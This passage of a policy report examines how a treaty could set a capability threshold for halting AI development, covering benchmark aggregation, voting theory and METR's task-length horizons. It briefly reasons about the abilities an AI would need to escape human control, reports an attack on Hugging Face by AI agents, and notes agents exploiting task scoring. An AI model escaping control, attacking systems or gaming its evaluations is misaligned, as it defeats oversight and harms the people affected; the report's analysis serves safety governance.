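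Fourati supports the measure partly by noting that GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things and could easily be close by chance. A better argument is that if "general" means having no crippling gaps, an average that ignores gaps is the wrong measure. Whether a halt should depend on generality in that sense is a separate question.

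### Inferring one scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids choosing domains and weights directly. The research group Epoch AI publishes it, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that each model has a single level of capability, C, and each benchmark a single level of difficulty, D. The expected score is

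score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. If α is 2 and the model is one unit above the benchmark, it gets about 88%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results, which in the paper were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

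The advantage is that the method can compare models that haven't taken the same tests. If models A and B share some benchmarks, and B and C share others, it can compare A with C. It can therefore track progress for years, even as individual benchmarks saturate.

The units of Epoch's index are arbitrary, as with temperature, so Epoch fixes two points. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, gives them as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. A drafter could set a trigger at 170, which would be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That trigger would be precise, but to relate it to human ability, testers would have to put people on the same scale, and people may not fit. The index needs questions to have the same order of difficulty for everybody, and the French trivia results suggest that the questions that are hard for models are often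 not the ones that are hard for people.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model, and use it for simplicity. Their predictions are fairly good on benchmarks with more than 25 results, explaining 71% of the variation in scores on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A model could therefore have an unremarkable index and still be unusually good at writing software, the kind of strength that worries people who want a halt.

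The index still depends on a choice of domains, because it reflects whichever benchmarks researchers have built. According to *Frontier Lag*, Epoch's collection covers coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing. None of these clusters is devoted to vision, hearing or remembering people's names for two days. A model with severe gaps in those areas would lose few points on the index but many on the AGI score.

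The choice of index seems to matter less for broad comparisons. *Frontier Lag* measured how far the models in published papers lagged behind the best available ones, and its main result had the same direction on two other scales. But a halt depends on exactly where one model falls relative to a threshold, and scales that agree on the direction of a broad result may still place that model differently.

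### What voting theory adds

Combining test results is a lot like combining votes. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, proposed using voting rules to rank AI systems because they thought that averaging might have created an illusion of progress. Voting has problems of its own, though. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

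- It works for any combination of rankings.
- It produces a consistent overall ranking.
- If every voter prefers A to B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on where they put C.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for these problems in a well-known set of results for 23 older language models on 57 academic subjects. They treated accuracy, speed and brevity as voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Each of these models loses to another by majority vote, so none is best. They then searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

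Averaging each model's rank avoids circles but violates Arrow's last condition. On a history test, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison. Claude 3 Opus then fell below GPT-3.5. This happened in 44 of the 57 subjects. A treaty that scored systems by rank would let a company change a rival's position by releasing a bad model.

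A trigger set at "better than people in most domains" can ban one system and allow another that beats it in most domains. Each verdict on its own avoids the problem in Arrow's theorem, because it is a majority vote between only two options, the system and the human standard, and such a vote can't go round in a circle. The conflict arises between verdicts on different systems. Suppose a law had banned every model that beat GPT-4 on most of the three measures in the formal logic example. It would have banned GPT-3.5 and allowed Qwen1.5, even though Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on most of them. The same could happen with people in GPT-4's place, and the company with the banned system would have a reasonable complaint.

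The problem is smaller when the measures agree. Gordienko and colleagues found that majority voting always gave a consistent ranking with three measures of accuracy, but did so only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. This makes general intelligence harder to measure, because a test of generality is supposed to include very different abilities. Gordienko and colleagues note a related 2024 finding by Zhang and Hardt that benchmark collections have to trade diversity against stability.

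Averaging scores is another way to avoid Arrow's theorem, which applies to rules that use only rankings, because an average also uses the size of each difference. But no theorem determines how many points of mathematics are worth one point of memory, so the parties must agree on that themselves.

### Whether the weakest or the strongest abilities should decide

A government that wanted development to continue could defend the minimum on safety grounds. A plan to escape human control would have many steps, and a system that couldn't do one of them would fail. If a system succeeds 99% of the time at eight of ten steps, 60% at the ninth and 10% at the tenth, the whole plan works less than 6% of the time. On this view, an AI that can't remember last week poses little threat, and halting its development would be a false alarm.

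This is right about plans that need the missing ability, but many plans don't. Few attacks on a power grid, for example, require reading the colors in a neon sign. A system can also work around a weakness by keeping notes, calling another program or paying a person to help. If the system can fail without consequences, a step that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries. The weakness protects people only when the plan needs the missing ability, the system can't easily replace it, and a failure is likely to expose the system.

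Recent events count against relying on such weaknesses. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues were still collecting elementary questions that leading models got wrong. An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents became public in July, and the agents did not need to be good at everything to carry it out.

That incident supports the opposite rule, under which a few superhuman abilities are enough to trigger a halt. Taken literally, though, a trigger based on the best score in any domain is useless. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century, so the halt would have started long ago and stopped a great deal of harmless work.

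A chosen subset is more sensible. The treaty could name the abilities that matter most for control, such as planning, persuasion, programming and deception, and trigger a halt when a system exceeds people in all of them. This is a minimum again, but over four abilities instead of ten. If there are several dangerous plans, each with its own list of required abilities, the natural rule combines both ideas: take the weakest required ability for each plan, then the highest of those results. In symbols, the danger level is

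max over plans j of (min over abilities i needed for plan j of sᵢ)

In the ten-domain example, the danger level is 100 if a dangerous plan needs only the eight strong abilities, but 10 if every dangerous plan needs the weakest ability. The average of 87 and the count of domains passed are the same in both cases.

To use the formula, drafters would have to know which plans are dangerous and what each requires. If nobody can list these in time, as defenders of a general trigger expect, drafters can use a count or an average across domains instead. This assumes that a system that beats people at most things probably also beats them at whatever turns out to matter, which is a reasonable bet if the list of domains is broad and varied.

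The minimum is the worst choice for a treaty meant to prevent loss of control. It gives the least warning, and a developer could avoid the halt indefinitely by keeping its models weak in one domain, for example by never training them to hear. A better rule would halt development when a system exceeds people either in a named set of control-related abilities or in a clear majority of a fixed list of domains. The first condition would cover a system that is excellent at hacking but can't remember faces, and the second would provide some protection against dangers that nobody had thought to name.

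## Measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete

A threshold based on performance across domains requires someone to choose the domains and defend the choice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, uses a single scale instead. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and calculates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. That length, measured in human working time, is the agent's 50% time horizon.

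Negotiators might like this scale because hours are easy to understand and it has no upper limit, whereas the AGI score stops at 100%. The scale is already influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the measure but reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits METR's chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown, and counts Senator Sanders among the campaigners.

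METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do. People often take it to mean how long an agent can work by itself, but agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed. Doing many short tasks doesn't lengthen an agent's horizon. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. METR's long tasks are ones that people can't easily split, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

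### From tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method in March 2025. They began with 170 tasks from three suites:

- SWAA has 66 tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script.
- HCAST contributes 97 tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours. A one-minute task is to look up a fact on Wikipedia, and a 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another after working out the rules from examples.
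- RE-Bench has seven research engineering tasks in machine learning, each eight hours long.

METR then timed people on the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. Most of these people were contractors with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no usable times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

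RE-Bench instead gives everyone eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours.

Next, Kwa and colleagues connected each AI model to a simple program that let it run commands on a computer, and had it attempt each task about eight times. A computer scored each attempt as a success or a failure, with no partial credit.

Finally, they fitted a curve to each agent's results, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of task length. They used a logarithm because the lengths run from seconds to days and each doubling of length seemed to reduce success by a fairly steady amount. The agent's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

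### The curve and its slope

The curve has the formula

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%. The slope determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, each doubling of length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. An agent with even odds on a 27-hour task would therefore have a 35% chance at 54 hours and a 65% chance at 13.5 hours.

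At the 80% horizon, p is 0.8, so the odds of success are four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so log₂ h − log₂ t must be 1.39 ÷ 0.6, or 2.31. The 50% horizon is therefore 2^2.31, or about 5, times as long as the 80% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours.

METR (2026) gives a shortcut for calculating the horizon at any success rate p: h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). This version uses natural logarithms, so a slope of 0.6 in the formula above corresponds to a β of about 0.87 here. Copying a slope from one formula into the other without converting it would give the wrong horizon.

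Other curves can pass through the same 50% point. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines one in which an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying. Its formula is p = 2^(−t/h). For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the two curves give:

| Chance of success | METR's curve, with β = 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
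|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 10% | 342 hours | 90 hours |

The evidence at the 80% success level favors METR's curve over a constant failure rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revised version of the paper, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. With a constant failure rate, 80% horizons would be only about three times shorter.

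The first and last rows are much less certain. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The 10% horizon, which matters most when an agent can keep retrying a task, is far longer than the longest tasks in the original suites.

### From one hour to 27

The best model in the March 2025 paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 212 days (about seven months) since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The revised version gives a doubling time of 207 days (166 to 240) and adds OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

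In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had scoring errors, or let an agent get a pass by exploiting the scoring. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models, including these:

| Model | Horizon on the original 170 tasks, in minutes | Horizon on the revised 228 tasks, in minutes |
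|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. This shortened the doubling time of the trend since 2023 from 165 days (confidence interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161), although no model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly from the old ones in their range of difficulty, and that it needs to define more carefully which tasks the suite should represent.

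Within weeks the models could do almost every task in the new suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because evaluators locate the 50% point by finding tasks that a model fails, and Opus 4.6 failed very few. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

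METR published its next major report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

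Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Going from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 27 in November is barely more than one doubling in nine months. This apparent slowdown is probably because the figures aren't comparable. The February estimate could have been as low as 5 hours or as high as 66, and if the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length, every model has a shorter horizon on them. Cotra forecast in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by March thought this much too conservative. The November figure is close to the January forecast, but because the tasks have changed, it doesn't show whether the forecast was too low.

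The faster pace matters more than the exact starting point. The March 2025 paper extrapolated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length in under ten months, around September 2027.

### How much error the numbers contain

Kwa and colleagues trust the trend in time horizons more than any single model's horizon, because the measurement errors mostly affect all models alike. If METR's two-hour tasks are unusually easy, every model that attempts them appears more capable, but the measured rate of improvement hardly changes.

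A reanalysis from November 2026 supports this. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from one or two people or a guess. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, or a little over four months of progress at the latest pace.

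ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, which might change the doubling time as well as the time horizons.

Horizon estimates are also less reliable when they rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models' horizons lay between one and four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks. If a model succeeds at about half of 14 tasks, the margin of error from the choice of tasks alone is about 26 percentage points either way. A company that trained its model on similar problems could raise the model's horizon considerably if it then completed two or three more tasks. METR's intervals account for the small number of tasks, but they can't account for a company training its model for the test.

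Kwa, the paper's lead author, largely agrees with the critics about precision. In a note on the measure's limitations that METR (2026) published in January, he stood by the core results but wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They found that it was close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. A model therefore needs only a fairly small improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30, but a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

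Current models are well past that flat stretch, but there may be others. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that tasks longer than 30 hours will follow the pattern of shorter ones. If week-long and month-long tasks were about equally hard for AI, a modest improvement could extend a model's time horizon from one week to one month. This matters for any agreement that would halt development at a set task length.

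### Whose hours they are

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave some real problems from METR's own software to both the staff who maintained it and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, presumably because the contractor first had to learn how the software worked.

The AI agents performed as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work for someone who already knew the project. But the experiment used only a handful of problems, and the gap may shrink on long tasks because an outsider eventually learns how the software works.

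Another bias runs in the opposite direction. METR measures a task's length using only successful human attempts, and on the longest tasks people failed more than half the time. Those who succeeded were probably faster than average, which makes these tasks look shorter than they are and the models look less capable. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

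Kwa and colleagues also tried measuring people's horizons in the same way as the models'. The result was about an hour and a half, even though METR paid people to work for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up on a hard task and move on to one that paid better.

This matters when somebody uses the data to decide whether AI has reached human level. One way is to find the task length at which people start to do better than the model. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from this calculation, which gave such a large number because Claude had roughly caught up with the people METR timed. The same analysis then assumes that well-paid people would try harder than METR's contractors and do about twice as well on the longest tasks. That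 one assumption cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from more than 800,000 years to 35.9 minutes. METR's ordinary horizon is much less sensitive to how hard people try, since it uses them only to set the length of each task. But two states that disagreed about whether AI had overtaken people could both cite METR's data.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. The instructions are complete, a computer can check the answer, nobody else is involved, the situation stays the same while the agent thinks, and a single mistake rarely ruins the whole attempt. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 ways in which real work tends to be messier and counted how many applied to each HCAST and RE-Bench task. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered the agents' success rate by about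 8 percentage points relative to the rate expected for a task of that length.

However, success on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between early 2023 and 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. That is fairly good evidence that messiness delays AI without stopping it, but even the messier half was tidier than ordinary office work.

More recently, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their employees use AI. It compared the length of the real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time with the length that people would extrapolate from METR's chart for equally capable models. The extrapolated length was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

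Those ratios are large, but they are stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements, because Naam calculated the comparison figures by converting Epoch's capabilities index into time horizons. If the companies were counting their own employees' time, the difference between employees and contractors could alone explain much of the gap. It is harder to explain away Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, METR's tasks overstate how fast AI is improving at real research as well as how capable it already is, though four months is a short period to judge by.

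*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports similarly disappointing results at Epoch AI. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work, and none of the models met the standard it sets for an employee.

METR has never claimed that its horizons apply to whole jobs. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a computer checks it. In November, METR tested models' judgment directly. According to Newsroom America, it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised by these failures and welcomed the move toward more creative tests. Kinniment and colleagues found that models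 are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

Tidy tasks, meaning those with a clear measure of success, may still be suitable for deciding when to halt AI development. They include breaking into a computer and much of the engineering in AI research. A model that could do a month of such work might be what a treaty's drafters wanted to prevent, even if it were very bad at office politics.

### Computing budgets and repeated attempts

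A horizon also depends on how much an evaluator spends on running the agent. METR sets limits on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and checks afterward whether the agent had enough. An agent with a larger budget can test its work, notice a mistake and start again, so a wealthy developer might get a longer horizon out of the same model. The published figure doesn't include the cost of running the agent, which may differ greatly between two agents with the same horizon.

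The software used to run the models also affects the estimates. When METR changed its evaluation software in January 2026, it ran five models on the original tasks with both versions. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while the estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78. The confidence intervals overlapped widely, but a more sensitive task-by-task comparison showed that o3 and the older GPT-4o did perform better with the old software.

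Repeated attempts help AI agents less than they would if each attempt were independent, because agents often either always succeed or always fail at a given task. An agent with an independent 50% chance on each attempt would have a 97% chance of at least one success in five. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so even with several tries it would solve only about two-thirds of them. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. A model's attempts at a given task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if each attempt were independent.

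A 50% horizon partly reflects which tasks an agent can do, and only partly how reliably it does them. An inspector who wanted to know whether a model could carry out a particular plan would learn more from testing it on something close to that plan than from its horizon.

### Horizons outside software

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the 27-hour horizon applies to those fields. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a field lagged software by a factor of 100, a model with a 27-hour horizon in programming would have a horizon of about 16 minutes in that field. Measuring abilities in hours therefore doesn't remove the problem that they are jagged.

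The measure may not work at all in some fields, because it depends on human time being a decent guide to how hard a task is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that AI fails at some spatial puzzles that take people seconds, and quickly does other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak connection between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding video, and that METR questioned whether a time horizon made sense there. Mertens and colleagues later found a weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, which is a more serious problem for using one time horizon to represent general ability.

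Mathematics allows a cleaner test, since the answers are easy to check. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical problems that are solved by writing programs. The method ranked models clearly and produced readable horizons at 50% and 80% success rates. But the horizons depended on which people's times were used as the human baseline, which problems were in the set and how many attempts each model had made, so the paper treats them as summaries of one benchmark. If one model had a three-hour horizon on these problems and another had a three-hour horizon on METR's tasks, that would not show that the two were equally capable.

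## Setting a task length as the number that starts a halt

A treaty could use METR's measure as a trigger by requiring the parties to halt development once any AI agent's time horizon reached a set length, such as one working month. No treaty draft or bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits computing power instead, and treats the arrival date of superintelligence as hard to predict.

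### Proposals so far

The most explicit proposal is in a LessWrong forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. It would halt development when an independent body judges that METR's 50% horizon has crossed two months. That figure is based on an estimate that a good researcher without AI needs about two months to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, will accept. The post calls the number somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive. Its main demand is that companies commit in advance to a concrete number and let someone else do the measuring.

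The post is a response to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI would halt development if a model reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement before the company had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level by becoming a superhuman research scientist, or by helping OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. If "several" means six, OpenAI would make 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to stop. Anthropic's threshold is lower, at double the usual rate of progress, but it also measures the speed of research, not the length of the tasks a model can do.

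Other proposals use different measures. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking models with the Epoch Capabilities Index and barring companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after its training ends. Rodriguez and Cox describe the same group's longer plan for an international slowdown as placing the pause at "top-expert-dominating AI", a level defined in words. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and a time horizon would be an obvious candidate for one.

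*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) prefers a compute limit to any capability test as the main trigger, because tests can't cover risks that nobody has identified. It would use broad capability tests only to lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. A time horizon could also be used to lower the limit, and errors in it would then matter less than if it started a halt directly.

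### When agents would reach the line

If the longest horizon is now h hours and doubles every D months, agents will reach a threshold of L hours in

D × log₂(L/h) months.

Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% horizon (h) at up to 27 hours and the doubling time (D) at about 3.6 months in November 2026. The table also shows a doubling time of seven months, roughly the average from 2019 to early 2025. The 80% columns start from 5.4 hours, estimated from the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons.

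| Threshold | 50% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 50%, every 7 months | 80%, every 3.6 months | 80%, every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 2 months | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 9.5 | 18 | 18 | 35 |
| Two working months (334 hours) | 13 | 25 | 21 | 42 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 22 | 43 | 31 | 60 |

Agents would need about 2.6 more doublings in task length to complete tasks that take a working month with 50% success. They would get there around September 2027 at the faster pace and in mid-2028 at the slower one. Reaching that length with 80% success would take about five doublings, or until May 2028 even at the faster pace. In March 2025 METR told the US government that AI might handle month-long tasks within five years, but at the recent pace it would do so in half that time.

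The faster pace might not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

An error in the estimated horizon has little effect on the forecast date. If the true figure is half or twice the estimate, the date moves by one doubling time, which is 3.6 or seven months depending on the pace of progress. A tenfold error moves it by only a year at the faster pace. This is probably the best argument for using task length. The parties could forecast when the threshold would be reached, disagree only within a fairly narrow range of dates, and prepare inspectors and laws in advance. But companies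 could make the same forecast, and would have a reason to finish as much training as possible before the halt.

Whether a task-length threshold would start a halt early enough depends on when one expects trouble. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects AI to dramatically automate and accelerate AI research during 2027, and gives a median date for superintelligence of perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. On that forecast, a threshold of one-month tasks at 50% success would start a halt with only a few months to spare, and the same task length at 80% success would be reached too late.

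### What the clause has to fix

States have agreed on numerical limits for technology that did not yet exist. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Finke cites as a precedent, limited the displacement and gun calibre of future warships. Its drafters defined "standard displacement" as the weight of water displaced by a ship ready for sea but carrying no fuel or reserve feed water, because each navy would otherwise have measured its ships in whatever way suited it. Some parties still violated the treaty. The drafters of a halt agreement would have to define a time horizon at least as carefully, and there are more ways to measure one.

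A rule that halts development at a task length given in months would first need to define "month". The LessWrong post estimates that agents will reach two-month tasks in roughly two years, with horizons doubling about every 3.5 months. Starting from 12 hours, that estimate is right if two months means 1,460 hours by the clock, but the wait is only 17 months if it means 334 working hours.

The task suite matters nearly as much. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a different set of machine learning problems and gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, compared with about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Even within METR's suite, METR found that leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. The model's high scores on those tasks seem to have been legitimate, not simply the result of leaked answers.

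Each of these choices can be converted into months of delay, using a doubling time of 3.6 months:

| Choice | Size of the difference | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks or WeirdML's | 12 or 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 months |
| With or without public tasks | 40% shorter without them | 3 months |
| 50% or 80% success | About a factor of five | 8 months |
| Central estimate or upper bound | 12 or 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 months |
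| Timing contractors or a project's own staff | Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long | 8 to 15 months |
| Working or calendar month | 167 or 730 hours | 8 months |

A government that wanted a later halt could gain a year or two by winning two or three of these arguments, without changing the task length that triggers it.

The keeper of the task suite under a treaty would also have to measure every leading model and have a rule for what happens when it finds its own mistake. METR has neither duty. It warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no published horizon. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to choose suitable software, repair broken tasks and check for agents that cheated. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected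 its measurements. Such gaps, delays and corrections are normal for a small research organization.

For **tools and computing budget**, the simplest rule is to let the agent use any software its developer has and spend as much on computing for each attempt as it would cost to have a person do the task. At $100 an hour, that is $16,700 for a month-long task. A lower limit might understate what a rich developer could get from the model, and with no limit, results would depend on how much the testers could afford.

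The **fields covered** could be software, machine learning and cybersecurity, as they are now. The clause should apply when a system reaches the threshold in any one of them, since an average would let weakness in one field postpone the halt. Drafters might instead want to use tasks from companies' real work, but the halt would then come at a very different date. Naam's comparison implies that in September OpenAI's systems could complete research tasks of only about 12 minutes at 80% success. Reaching a working month from there would take nearly ten doublings, or about three years at the faster pace.

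The choice of which end of the confidence interval triggers a halt affects companies' behavior as well as the date of the halt. If a halt begins when the upper end reaches the threshold, companies have a reason to help pay for better tests, because a narrower interval lets them continue for longer. For example, when METR added more long tasks in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from more than 20 hours to about 12, although the central estimate rose. If the lower end must reach the threshold, companies benefit from tests that are too imprecise to show that a model has reached it.

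Evaluators have to renew a task suite because models master the tasks and questions leak. METR could test only 14 of its 33 models on its revised suite, in part because some were no longer available and others needed different software. Unless the same models are tested on both the old and new suites, nobody can tell whether a longer time horizon reflects a better model or easier tasks. Developers should therefore have to keep a few old models available for testing.

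A clause that settled these points might read as follows. It is an illustration and does not come from any treaty text:

> The Parties shall halt the training and further development of general-purpose AI when any AI system, or group of systems working together, reaches a 50% time horizon of 167 hours in any field listed in Annex A. The Agency shall measure the time horizon using the tasks, tools and computing budget in Annex B. It shall treat the threshold as reached when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the time horizon is 167 hours or more. The Agency shall replace at least one-third of the tasks each year, after testing the same reference systems on the old and new tasks.

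Most of the difficulty is in the annexes. The second sentence also greatly affects when the halt would start. If the upper bound were 5.5 times the central estimate, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, the halt would start at a measured horizon of 30 hours, within weeks of the November figure of 27 hours. If a better task suite brought the upper bound down to 2.4 times the central estimate, the halt would start at 70 hours, around April 2027.

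### Supplying month-long tasks

METR's original suite had few tasks longer than a working day. Testing whether an agent has reached a 167-hour trigger would require many tasks of about that length, including some that the best agents still fail.

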